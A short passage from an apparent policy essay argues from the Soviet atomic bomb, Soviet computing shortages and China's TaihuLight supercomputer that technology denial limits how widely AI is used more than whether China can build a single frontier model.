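Including the atomic bomb would weaken the pattern. The United States kept the design secret, and building a bomb took rare skills, yet the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, four years after the first American test. It had spies inside the American project, gave the work the highest priority and needed only a few bombs. TaihuLight was also a priority project that needed relatively few parts. In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important small projects, but that other Soviet users would face shortages and delays. If denial works the same way in AI, it will do less to stop China from building one frontier model than to limit how many people and companies can use it.
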